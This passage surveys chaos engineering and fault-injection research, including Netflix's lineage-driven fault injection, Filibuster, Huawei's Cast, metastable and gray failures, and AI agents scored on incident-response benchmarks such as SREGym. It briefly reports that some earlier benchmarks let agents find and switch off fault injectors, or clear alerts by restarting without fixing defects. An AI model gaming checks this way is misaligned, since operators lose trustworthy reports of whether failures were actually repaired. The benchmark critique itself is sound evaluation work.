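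Inside Google, some departments outside engineering also resisted because they saw only the risk and expense, and some operations teams thought their own continuous testing was enough. The operations teams were partly right, since *Weathering the Unexpected* recommends testing routine failures, such as moving a single service to its backup, throughout the year and saving the big event for complicated failures that involve several teams. Krishnan found that how an organisation had handled earlier outages best predicted whether it would cooperate. Teams that had looked for causes were almost always eager to join, while those that had looked for someone to blame were reluctant.

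### Can a drill feel like a real emergency?

John Allspaw, who ran smaller exercises at the online marketplace Etsy, doubted that game days prepare people for the hardest part of an outage. In *Training Organizational Resilience in Escalating Situations*, on the blog Kitchen Soap, he wrote that the game days companies had described publicly mainly tested infrastructure and applications, under controlled conditions and with a narrow range of failures. (Facebook's drills, for instance, had never included the kind of network failure that took the company offline in 2021.) He thought such exercises build confidence but do not expose people to the mental load of diagnosing a real, unfamiliar failure.

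In the same post, Allspaw gave a partial reply by passing on advice from researchers who study how teams handle escalating emergencies. They think organisers can design for this load. A scenario can include problems that people cannot solve within their normal roles. It can offer actions whose consequences are important but hard to foresee, so that the team has to say aloud what it expects to happen. It can begin with strong clues that point to a familiar problem, then give much weaker clues that the problem is different, to see whether the team notices. It can also produce so many new warnings that people change their diagnosis with each one, which the researchers call "thematic vagabonding".

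Allspaw wanted to believe that someone could build such a drill, but he still thought nothing taught as well as a real outage. DiRT met part of his objection because its participants were tired, their experts were missing, and one failure often led to others that nobody had planned. A lockout that surprises even the organisers is an unfamiliar failure. But participants knew that an exercise was due and that a command centre full of experts was ready to end it, which must have taken away some of their fear of making things worse.

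### AI agents as the responders

Companies now also use AI in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping live systems running. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google is building agents that respond to failures on their own, because AI tools produce code faster than people can review it. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, found the company's Claude models extremely good at reading logs during incidents but still weak at telling a cause from a coincidence.

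In exercises that test AI agents, the agent takes the place of the staff. Researchers inject a fault into a test cluster, a group of machines running a sample application, and score how well the agent diagnoses and repairs the fault. The scenarios in one such benchmark, SREGym, are called "failure drills" in its description for the ACM CAIS conference (2026).

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets 90 problems on applications such as a hotel-booking site, with simulated customers. An AI agent can read measurements and logs and run commands on the cluster. It first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares this with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about the fault's location, its nature and how far its effects reach. The three topics count equally and the pass mark is seven ninths, so an agent that gets one topic completely wrong scores at most six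 ninths and fails. The agent then attempts a repair, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system has recovered.

Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for this work, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They ran every problem three times, both in a quiet cluster and with unrelated minor disturbances. They did not test the newest models.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
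|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The disturbances misled agents in much the way that the researchers Allspaw cited had wanted to mislead people. All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. Several times an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit that explanation.

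Agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks did not include. Without disturbances in the cluster, Claude Code's success rate for both tasks was 61% on problems taken from those benchmarks and 28% on the new kinds, while Codex's fell from 58% to 15%. The exact figures mean little because there were only 13 new problems. Claude Code scored 49% on them with disturbances present, even though disturbances are unlikely to help.

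In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application every time, and neither suggested checking the disk. Other problems involved metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone. To cause one, Clark and colleagues set programs to wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times, added heavy traffic, and then briefly strained the processors. The requests timed out together and the retries kept the system overloaded, much as repeated renewals did in the AWS outage of October 2025. Agents reliably found the bad settings or some other part of the problem, but none identified both interacting parts.

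An agent can also fix a failure it has misdiagnosed. This happened in 22% to 62% of the runs with a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes it saw that the failure persisted and reconsidered. These were real fixes, because SREGym checks the repair. Clark and colleagues criticised two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, for running their fault injectors where an agent could find them and switch them off. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, a program that just kept restarting things could clear the alert without fixing the defect.

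Other benchmarks give the agent saved data to investigate. Lyu (2026) argued in *Cloud-OpsBench* that live clusters make fair comparison hard because the evidence varies between runs. Clark and colleagues objected to this reasoning because a snapshot can't test repairs or the skill of probing a system and watching how it responds. Lyu's method does make it easier to see how an agent reached its answer. The best of eleven models found the root cause in 78% of cases on one application and 68% on another, but in about three cases out of ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it.

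The company Artificial Analysis turned ITBench into *ITBench-AA* (2026), which tests how well agents diagnose 59 saved incidents. An agent that misses any true cause of an incident scores zero on it. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so an agent that names both causes of an incident and adds two wrong ones gets 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026. Longer investigations did not help. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms, or the fault injector itself, to their list of causes.

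By late November, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* had risen to 56.2%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. Scores depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 scored below 50% on ITBench-AA but scores about 92% on *RCA Bench*, which is made by Edge Delta, a company that sells monitoring software. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score 100% on RCA Bench.

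A diagnosis may not need an agent. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) used ordinary code to gather evidence from the cluster and a cheap model called Jev to choose among prepared answers. In October 2026, this system passed 80 of 105 diagnoses on 21 SREGym faults, with a median time of 14.6 seconds, though it did not attempt repairs. It passed 16 faults in all five attempts and failed the other five every time, so the 105 diagnoses provide little more information than 21 would. The code that gathered the evidence also performed much of the diagnosis.

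A responder can also make an outage worse. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) gives an agent 0.2 points for noticing the fault, 0.3 for diagnosing it, 0.3 for fixing it and 0.2 for causing no new harm. An agent that fixes the fault but breaks something else can still score 0.8, which seems generous for a live system.

Odmark and colleagues used the score to test whether an agent improves when it can look up reports of past incidents. In a controlled test with 60 runs, the gain was 3.9 percentage points and not statistically significant. An early comparison had suggested a gain of 19%, but this came from selection bias, and small samples had exaggerated other effects about threefold. The researchers think much of the published evidence for operations agents has the same weaknesses, since it often comes from incidents in live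 systems, with no comparison against the same system without the agent.

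## How are the faults to inject chosen?

Each of Monocle's experiments disturbed a single dependency, and Netflix had time for only some of them, so Monocle ranked them. Choosing is much harder when faults are combined. *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, a talk by UC Santa Cruz computer scientist Peter Alvaro and former Netflix engineer Kolton Andrus, gives the example of a request that needs 100 services. Each service may be up or down, so there are 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

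| Services that fail together | Possible combinations | Time needed at one experiment per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 4,950 | 83 minutes |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 45 days |
| 7 | 16 billion | 507 years |
| Any number | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years |

Even this count leaves out slow responses and the different errors a service can return. The timing of a fault can also matter. Zhang and Ferydouni (2021) built a tool that can make a fault depend on which messages the services have already exchanged, and reported that this could catch a new class of bugs.

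### Random choice and expert choice

Chaos Monkey picks its targets at random, which requires almost no knowledge of the system. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016), Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues argued that random choice is unlikely to find "deep" failures, which need a particular combination of faults. If an outage happens only when two particular services out of 100 fail together, a random pair has a 1 in 4,950 chance of causing it. Random choice also wastes time on faults that cannot affect the user, such as the loss of a service that the user's request never calls.

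The alternative is to have an expert choose the faults. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon described how a chaos engineer does this. The engineer talks to the teams that own the services, studies records of real requests and forms a mental picture of how the system copes with faults, then looks for a set of faults that would defeat every way of coping. Users of Jepsen, a tool for testing databases, do much the same. As far as Alvaro and Tymon knew, Jepsen's inventor, Kyle Kingsbury, had himself found every bug reported using the tool.

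Experts can find rare and serious failures that random choice would miss. But they have to study the system again whenever it changes, and their understanding stays in their heads. They are also unlikely to test dependencies that nobody knows about, like the ones Google discovered by taking whole sites offline.

Some teams write the experts' judgement down, as in Monocle's scores. However, one of the lessons Hochstein listed from Netflix was that the team's own rules of thumb limited the design of its experiments. MIT PSAS's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a set of slides by a Google engineer, combines chaos engineering with STPA, a form of hazard analysis. The analyst starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. This makes the reasoning easier for others to check, but an expert still has to do the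 analysis.

### Working backwards from a success

Lineage-driven fault injection (LDFI), which Alvaro and two colleagues introduced in 2015, automates much of the expert's reasoning. The lineage of a result is everything that contributed to it. A system tolerates faults by having more than one way to reach a good result, so LDFI looks for faults that would block all of them. It works in a loop:

1. Run the system without faults and pick a successful result.
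2. Trace what produced the result, including any alternative routes to it.
3. Write a logical formula for the faults that would break every route, and use a solver to find the smallest sets of faults that satisfy it.
4. Inject one of these sets. If the result fails, the experiment may have found a bug. If it succeeds, the system must have used a route missing from the formula, so add the route and solve again.

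Alvaro and Andrus illustrated this with a write, a request to save some data. A client sends the data to two replicas, A and B, in two broadcasts, X and Y. The write succeeds if at least one replica stores the data from either broadcast, so it can succeed in four ways: X to A, Y to A, X to B and Y to B.

A route breaks if either its replica or its broadcast fails. If each letter now stands for the failure of that part, all four routes break when

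*(A or X) and (A or Y) and (B or X) and (B or Y)*

This is simple enough to solve by hand. If replica A keeps working, the first two brackets require both X and Y to fail, which also satisfies the other two. If A fails, that satisfies the first two brackets, and the other two require either B to fail or both X and Y to fail. The smallest sets are therefore {A, B}, which is both replicas, and {X, Y}, which is both broadcasts.

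No single fault breaks every route, and neither does a mixed pair such as A and X, because the data can still reach B through Y. The four parts can fail in 16 combinations, including the one in which nothing fails. Seven of these break every route, and each of the seven contains {A, B} or {X, Y}, so two experiments, one for each pair, are enough to begin with.

The first experiment, crashing both replicas, will lose the data. That may not be a bug, because a system with two copies is not usually expected to survive the loss of both. Engineers still have to decide which faults the system should tolerate.

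The second experiment blocks both broadcasts. If the client reports to the user that it has saved the data, the experiment has found a bug. If the client instead gets no reply from either replica and sends a third broadcast, Z, the write succeeds by a route that the formula did not include. Adding *(A or Z) and (B or Z)* to the formula changes the smallest sets to {A, B} and {X, Y, Z}, and the loop continues.

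The first version of LDFI, Molly, simulated small distributed programs. According to Alvaro and Tymon, it found bugs in several standard methods for copying data and coordinating machines, and it reproduced a bug in Kafka that Kingsbury had first found by hand. Molly needed orders of magnitude fewer runs than random injection. If it runs out of sets of faults to try, the simulated program has no bug of this kind for that input, within the user's limits on the faults and the length of the run.

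### What Netflix had to change

Molly could only test programs written in Dedalus, a research language. Netflix had too many programs to rewrite, and it did not always have the source code for those its partners supplied. Alvaro and colleagues therefore replaced the detailed lineage with call graphs, which record which services helped answer a request.

A call graph shows only the route that a request took. If the Ratings service is working, for example, the graph doesn't show that a fallback exists. Netflix's version of LDFI has to discover fallback routes by experiment. It makes Ratings fail, and if the next request succeeds by using a service called RatingsFallback, it adds the new route to its model.

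LDFI also needs to repeat the same request with different faults. Netflix could not do this on its live system, because the services change constantly and repeating a customer's request might alter the customer's data. The team instead sorted requests into classes by the set of services they use, and treated all the requests in a class as repeats of one another.

However, Zuul has to attach the fault to a request as it arrives, before anyone knows which services the request will use. The team trained a classifier to predict the request's class from details such as the web address and device type. The slides show a simpler method, where the program reads the class from the request itself. For example, a request for bookmarks, a playlist name and ratings goes into the class "bookmarks,playlist,ratings".

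The team also needed a way to tell whether a request had succeeded. Some services returned "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request, even when the customer saw an error, so Alvaro and colleagues used reports from customers' devices instead. If a device sent no report, they counted the request as a failure, because some of the injected faults had broken the reporting too. They tried each set of faults on several requests and counted it as a bug only if more than 75% of those requests failed, so that unrelated errors would not mislead them. However, this threshold excludes a fault that breaks only half of the requests in a class.

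### The App Boot results

Alvaro and colleagues described how this worked for App Boot, the request that starts the Netflix app and loads a member's first list of videos. LDFI first disabled a cache that held the finished list. The app still started because another service rebuilt the list with help from several others. After that, whenever LDFI disabled this cache, it also disabled something on this alternative route.

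It covered App Boot in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could prevent people from streaming. Alvaro and Andrus's slides from March 2016 give only 6, but that was probably an early count, because the October 2016 paper and the slides for a later version of their talk, *Monkeys in Lab Coats II*, both give 11.

Comparing LDFI's 200 experiments with the 2^100 possible combinations overstates its advantage, because nobody would try every combination. Failing each of 100 services alone takes 100 experiments, and failing every pair takes another 4,950. Only "several" of the 11 failures involved a combination, so a team that failed one service at a time would presumably have found the rest. LDFI's advantage is that it found those combinations without thousands of experiments. Alvaro and colleagues did not compare it on App Boot with choosing faults at random or by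 expert judgment.

### When there are still too many sets

LDFI can produce far too many sets to test, especially in well-protected systems. Suppose a request can succeed by any of four routes, each with 30 calls, and no two routes share a call. Every smallest set then contains one call from each route, so there are 30^4 = 810,000 of them. *FastFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that for a request of this size, solving the formula with a general-purpose solver, which earlier tools also used, could take more than 164,661 seconds, or nearly two days.

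FastFI is faster because its solver is designed for formulas like the one above, which never require a part to keep working. It also adjusts the maximum number of simultaneous faults as results come in. In tests on four sample applications, it cut total fault injection time by an average of 76% compared with earlier tools. Other researchers have tried to run fewer experiments. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) proposes using earlier results to decide which sets of faults to try first. *Automated Network-Level Fault Injection Testing of Microservice Architectures* presents Reynard, a tool that uses the results of each run to determine which combinations it can skip. Reynard injects faults into the network traffic, so it does not depend on the programs' language. It has found one previously unknown bug.

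Most requests are simpler than this. In an hour of data from the Chinese company Alibaba, 83% of the distinct requests made ten calls or fewer. Many systems also have so little protection against faults that they don't need such a clever search. Tan and colleagues tested three pages of a sample online shop by making 19 calls fail, one at a time. Seventeen of these faults produced an error page, and only the calls that fetched advertisements could fail without causing one.

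### Finding the faults before release

Christopher Meiklejohn, who developed the tool Filibuster as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks engineers run many chaos experiments on live systems unnecessarily. Filibuster runs on a programmer's own computer and starts from an ordinary test that already passes.

*What is Service-level Fault Injection Testing?* (Meiklejohn, 2021) explains the method with a test that requests an audiobook. Filibuster first runs the test without faults. Each time one service calls another, Filibuster schedules an extra run for every way that the call could fail, such as a timeout or a lost connection. It also scans the called service's source code for errors that the service might return. If a fault causes the program to make a new call, perhaps to a fallback, Filibuster schedules failures for that call too.

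Filibuster searches exhaustively within its fault model, so the number of runs can grow quickly. If a service makes three calls, and each can succeed, time out or lose its connection, there are up to 3^3 = 27 runs. Filibuster skips runs that would only repeat behaviour it has already tested.

Many runs will fail at first, because the original test assumed that everything would work. The programmer then has to specify what should happen under each fault. For example, the audiobook should still play if the service that collects statistics is down. These specifications take some effort to write, but they give a much more precise oracle than the number of videos viewers start, which may barely change if a bug affects only a few customers.

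In *Understanding why Resilience Faults in Microservice Applications Occur*, Meiklejohn (2022) selected 50 conference talks on chaos engineering and related methods, from 32 companies, to find out what kinds of bugs companies look for. The paper describes an experiment at the travel company Expedia that checked that a program would call a second service if the first was unavailable. A programmer can check this without shutting down a live server by replacing the first service with a dummy that returns an error.

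An outage at the audiobook company Audible began when the audio files for a book were available but its chapter descriptions were missing. The program that delivered the book had no code for this situation and returned an error. The app retried several times and then showed a vague message, and customers kept pressing the retry button. The extra requests overloaded the whole service. A simple test could have found the missing error handling.

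Meiklejohn concluded that chaos engineering is "sufficient, but not necessary" for finding many of these bugs. He accepted that engineers need the real cloud, under load, to find some others. For example, a fallback that uses more computing power than the normal route may work on a laptop but crash when thousands of customers need it at once. Engineers also need the cloud to test the settings that add machines as demand rises.

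The argument is persuasive for faults like the one at Audible, but the survey is weak evidence of how common such faults are. Only four companies (Audible, Expedia, Mailchimp and Netflix) gave enough detail for Meiklejohn to rebuild their systems in a laboratory and find the bug there. Filibuster could find all the bugs he rebuilt, which is unsurprising given that each could be reproduced in a laboratory. A bug that depended on the layout of a data centre, like Cloudflare's, could hardly have been reproduced there.

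Better evidence comes from *Resilient Microservice Applications, by Design, and without the Chaos*, Meiklejohn's 2024 thesis. Working with a large American food delivery company that had more than 500 services, he found previously unknown bugs before the code reached customers. He also discovered a weakness in the method. If a test still passes after a fault, a programmer may not ask whether it should have passed, and can miss a bug that has no visible effect yet. He changed the process so that programmers must state when they expect a fault to make no difference.

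Filibuster does not inject malformed or incorrect replies, so it would probably miss a fault that only invalid data activates, like the one in AWS's support website.

### Replaying real requests at Huawei

Huawei Cloud uses a method that falls between Filibuster and a live experiment. *Cast* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records real customers' requests and replays them to a fresh copy of a service while injecting faults. The requests are realistic, but a failure does not affect the customers who made them.

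Old requests often contain details that have expired, such as a time or a session number. Cast looks for values that appear in both a request and its reply but differ from one request to another, and replaces them with new ones. This raised the share of requests it could replay from below 80% to 98.3%.

Chen and colleagues rejected LDFI because they thought it needed system models that were too detailed for hundreds of fast-changing services. This objection is fair for Molly, but less so for Netflix's version, which learned its model from call graphs. Cast uses a simpler rule, scoring a request higher if it involves more operations, uses a wider variety of components or takes longer, on the assumption that complicated requests have more ways to go wrong. It then tests the highest-scoring request from each of the highest-scoring interfaces (the points where requests enter a service).

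The faults come from a library of specific errors, such as a database timeout or a lost connection to a cache, which the team compiled from manuals, past incidents and interviews with engineers. Alvaro and Tymon had suggested injecting only delays, at the boundaries between components. They guessed that this would reveal most bugs in fault handling, because ordinary unit tests can cover errors and corrupted replies.

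Cast also removes tests that seem redundant. If many services use the same database operation, Cast tests a random sample of about three. If one request repeats an operation, it injects a fault only into the last occurrence, when the program has the most unfinished work to undo.

In each test, all requests must succeed before the fault is injected. While the fault is active, the success rate should typically fall to 30% or less, showing that the fault has taken effect. Afterwards it must return to at least 80%. The expected drop is almost the opposite of Netflix's usual hypothesis that viewers will notice nothing, and Cast therefore mainly tests recovery. Cast uncovered one program that had no time limit on its calls to an outside service and never processed another request after an injected timeout.

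Huawei had used Cast for over eight months when the paper appeared. In four large applications, it had found 137 suspected vulnerabilities, and developers had confirmed 89 of them (65%). The team also tested Cast on 48 known bugs. The abstract puts the detection rate at 90%, but according to the results section Cast found 37 of the bugs, or 77%. Cast created a relevant test for only 40 of the 48, and 37 out of 40 is 92.5%, so the abstract's figure may refer to those 40.

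Of the 11 bugs that Cast missed, five were in code that the six hours of recorded requests never used. Three were in interfaces whose complexity scores were too low. For the other three, Cast ran the right test but wrongly marked it as passed. Cast also raised 14 false alarms, five of them because a service had responded to the fault in a limited but acceptable way.

Chen and colleagues argued that a rough method that runs every day is more useful than a perfect one that takes too much work to run often. Cast records what it has tested, so later runs can reach the interfaces that earlier ones skipped. This should help with the three low-scoring bugs, but not with code that no recorded request uses.

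### Experiments that language models plan

Engineers who run a chaos experiment have to choose the steady state, write the hypothesis and repair whatever breaks, as well as choose the fault. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a system that gives all of these jobs to language models. It was developed at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT and tests programs that run on Kubernetes.

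ChaosEater needs only the program's configuration files, but it can also take instructions. It starts the program on a test cluster, and one agent reads the files and lists possible weaknesses. Other agents choose measures of steady state, such as the number of running copies of a service, check their current values and set thresholds. They then write a script to check each threshold. Another agent invents a scenario, such as a cyberattack or a Black Friday sale, and chooses faults that Chaos Mesh can inject to imitate it. The hypothesis is that all the scripts will still pass.

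Chaos Mesh then runs the experiment, and scripts check the system before and after the faults and sometimes during them. If every script passes, ChaosEater stops and writes a summary. Otherwise one agent diagnoses the problem, another edits the configuration files, and the experiment runs again.

Kikuta and colleagues tried this on two systems with known flaws, running ChaosEater five times on each. One was a small web server that they had set never to restart after a crash. The other was Sock Shop, a sample online shop in which they gave the front end one copy and every other service two.

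| System | Configuration files | Runs that fixed the flaw | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 2 | 5 of 5 | $0.21 | 11 minutes |
| Sock Shop | 29 | 4 of 5 | $0.84 | 25 minutes |

This is cheap, but the flaws were easy to find. An engineer could have spotted both by reading the configuration files, which is also the first thing ChaosEater does. In an extended version of the paper, *Fully Automating Chaos Engineering with Large Language Models* (2025), Kikuta and colleagues acknowledge that ChaosEater fails to find new hidden problems in systems that are already fairly resilient, and they rate it as no better than a human engineer and possibly worse. ChaosEater used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a similar system would probably do better with models from late 2026.

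Agents write the hypothesis and scripts test it, but no person checks the hypothesis before the experiment. Kikuta and colleagues chose scripts because they give consistent results that people can inspect, but a script can consistently test for the wrong thing. In the fifth Sock Shop run, the shop met the agents' hypothesis, so the agents changed nothing and the front end still had only one copy. Kikuta and colleagues counted this as a valid experiment.

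Two outside engineers and three language models later rated one run on each system, and all of them gave every stage at least three points out of five. One of the models was GPT-4o, which was therefore rating its own output. The reviewers also suggested more complicated experiments, such as ones where a single failure affects several services indirectly.

ChaosEater runs only in development environments. Before anyone uses it on a live system, Kikuta and colleagues want tighter control of the blast radius and a separate system to monitor ChaosEater. They also want safeguards to stop attackers from using it to damage the services it tests.

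Later tools automate some of the same work. Red Hat's *Krkn-AI* (2025) introduced a tool that discovers experiments on Kubernetes systems, runs them and analyses the results. It finds the experiments with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the most promising candidates. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk by Nereida Woo and Hans Nesbitt, describes a group of AI agents that list the parts of a customer's system and propose hypotheses to test with Amazon's fault injection service. According to the summary, this approach shortens resilience testing "from weeks to days", but that doesn't show whether the agents choose better faults than an engineer would.

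## How much does a passed experiment show?

A passed experiment shows that the system coped with one particular fault, given its state and load at the time. It may still fail if a different fault occurs in the same place, or if the same fault occurs an hour later.

Netflix engineers made calls to one of the company's services return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in Eureka, the directory that programs use to look up one another's addresses. The experiment had imitated a service that replies with an error, but in the incident callers had no address to send a request to. Basiri and colleagues gave this as an example of the limits of their fault injector, FIT, which could cause only one type of error at each point in the code.

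A pass also depends on what the engineers measure. Netflix judges its experiments mainly by total video starts, and some types of television have very few users. If a model that accounts for 0.1% of video starts stopped working entirely, the total would fall by 0.1%, which nobody would notice among the ordinary ups and downs. Netflix could include a larger share of those televisions in each experiment, but the team was reluctant to do so because a failure would then affect more of their owners.

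One way to choose faults is to copy those that already happen. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) does this for system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, for example to open a file. Linux has more than 300 system calls and over 100 error codes, and many combinations never occur. The paper's tool, Phoebe, records which calls fail naturally and then makes the same calls fail more often. It raises a very rare error to a fixed rate such as 1%, holds a fluctuating error at its highest observed rate, and multiplies the rate of a steady one. Phoebe found weaknesses in both programs tested, an email server and a file downloader. However, a pass covers only kinds of error that have already happened.

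### When the monitor and the user disagree

Most fault injection imitates an obvious failure, such as a stopped server or a call that returns an error. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) blamed most cloud incidents on subtler faults, such as a network that loses some of its messages. They based this on their experience with Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and gave no count. They defined a gray failure as a problem that at least one program using the system detects but the system's own monitoring misses. Repairs usually start only after the monitoring detects a problem, so gray failures tend to go unrepaired.

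This happened to some of Azure's virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. The machines had severe network problems, caused for example by a faulty driver. A program called the compute manager detects broken machines by checking for heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is running. Each virtual machine sent its heartbeats through a helper program on the same physical server, not over its own network connection, so they kept arriving while the customer's programs could hardly reach anything. Recovery did not begin until a customer reported the problem.

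An experiment that shut down one of these virtual machines would probably have passed, because the heartbeats would have stopped and the compute manager would have reacted. Cutting the machine's network connection would have been a better test, but only if the engineers had checked how the customer's programs were affected. If they had relied on the compute manager's records, they would have seen the machine listed as healthy and recorded another pass.

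Gray failures can also turn redundancy into a weakness. Azure's data centres have several interchangeable core switches, which pass messages between servers. If one switch stops, the network sends messages through the others. If it only drops messages at random, the network typically keeps using it. Suppose a request needs replies from *m* servers, and each exchange goes through one of *n* switches at random. The chance that the request uses one particular switch is

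*1 − ((n − 1) / n)^m*

With 4 switches and 20 servers, the chance that a request crosses a given switch at least once is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. With 16 switches and 100 servers, it is 99.8%. A single bad switch can delay nearly every request, and each extra switch is one more that could go bad. An experiment that turned off a switch would pass and make the extra switches seem to have no downside.

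Huang and colleagues recommended measuring something close to what users experience, for instance by sending test messages between servers. Netflix's video starts are one such measure, but a total can hide a gray failure that affects only a few people, as in the example of the rare televisions.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some of the problems in SREGym were metastable failures, in which a system's own reaction to a temporary shock keeps it overloaded after the shock has ended. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* and warned that "nothing in the past points to their possibility". This is a problem for any method that picks its faults from past incidents.

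For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They concluded that these had caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied. The reports were often vague, so some of these classifications are educated guesses.

The researchers also deliberately caused such failures in a database with three copies. A client program sent it about 6,200 requests a second, waited up to three seconds for each reply and retried up to four times. The researchers briefly cut the processor power available to the main copy, then restored it and let the client keep sending requests.

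| Cut in processor power | Length of cut | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the second experiment, retries pushed the traffic to about 20,000 requests a second. Only about 600 of these succeeded, even though the processor was back at full power. The researchers ran the workload for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. An engineer who chose any of the other three settings would have recorded a pass. The table has only one result for each setting, so the exact boundary between passing and failing may well move from run to run.

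The same paper gives a formula for a load at which this cannot happen:

*safe load = normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity)*

The two terms in brackets are the factors by which load can grow and capacity can shrink. If a client may retry twice, one request can become three, so the load factor is 3. If capacity does not shrink, its factor is 1. A server that can handle 300 requests a second is then safe below 100 requests a second, however severe the shock. If the client may retry forever, no load is safe.

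Companies knowingly run above this level because staying below it wastes money. In an example from the paper, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the company serve 3,000. This works until the cache empties and all 3,000 requests go to the database.

A test at Twitter caused a metastable failure. Engineers were sending extra traffic to an important service on a busy day to check that it could handle peak load. The service had been running for years and had regular stress tests. As requests queued up, they took up memory, and the program spent more time on garbage collection, which finds and frees memory no longer in use. This slowed the requests down, so the queue grew. Operators began to reduce the traffic 83 minutes into the recording. Even when traffic was more than 20% below its level before the peak, the share of successful requests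 was still falling, and the service recovered only after a restart. The earlier stress tests had evidently not ruled out this kind of failure.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing the parts separately misses these faults. Each part's response to trouble is sensible in isolation but makes things worse for another part. For example, a client retries when it gets no reply, and a server works through its queue. Together, they can reach a point where the server spends much of its time answering retries of requests it has already served.

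In their simulation, the server could process 35 requests per step and normally received 30, and the client retried every four steps. The server recovered from one surge in traffic, but after another its backlog grew without limit. The researchers' preferred fix was for the server to handle original requests before retries. They also studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. An alarm triggered only by slow replies could miss a failure like that.

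Trying every combination of shock, duration and load on a live system would be slow and dangerous. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) proposed predicting the dangerous conditions with simulators, imitation services and mathematical models of queues. Engineers could use such predictions to choose experiments close to the boundary between safe and dangerous conditions, where a pass would be more informative.

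### What Facebook and AWS had rehearsed

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's services went offline for about six hours, as Richard (2022) later confirmed for the company in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Facebook (2021) explained on 5 October that, during routine maintenance, someone had issued a command meant to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command instead disconnected all the data centres. A program that audits such commands should have blocked it, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

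The outage then exposed a weakness in a protective measure. Facebook's smaller sites answer requests from the internet for the company's addresses. A site that cannot reach the data centres stops advertising itself, because the lost contact is taken as a sign that its own connection is faulty. This works well when one site is faulty, but this time every site lost contact at once and withdrew, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

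For years the company had run "storm" drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated losing the backbone. When the backbone failed, many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate stopped working, and so did their separate emergency network. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down.

The drills did help with the restart. Power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practised restoring the load gradually, and Facebook credited the drills with a fairly quick recovery once the backbone was up. AIwire (2016) quoted Facebook's Jay Parikh as saying the company learned from early drills that a region was quick to take down but much harder to restore. It then invested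 in tools to make restoration more predictable. The drills therefore seem to have improved the recovery steps they covered, though the only evidence is the company's own judgement.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since made the drills harsher. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes exercises that cut the power to an entire region, with no preparation just beforehand. The protections had already worked in smaller areas within a single data centre, but engineers found new weaknesses when they tested a region, which is 50 to 60 times larger.

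One weakness involved Twine, the system that starts Meta's other programs. Twine consists of several programs, and if two of them each need the other to be running first, neither can start after a blackout. Meta now tests for such loops before releasing new code, and has a recovery kit to start Twine if the tests miss one. Another weakness was in the signal that shuts programs down when power fails. It also shut down the programs coordinating the shutdown, so some services never received the signal. Meta changed the coordinating programs to ignore it.

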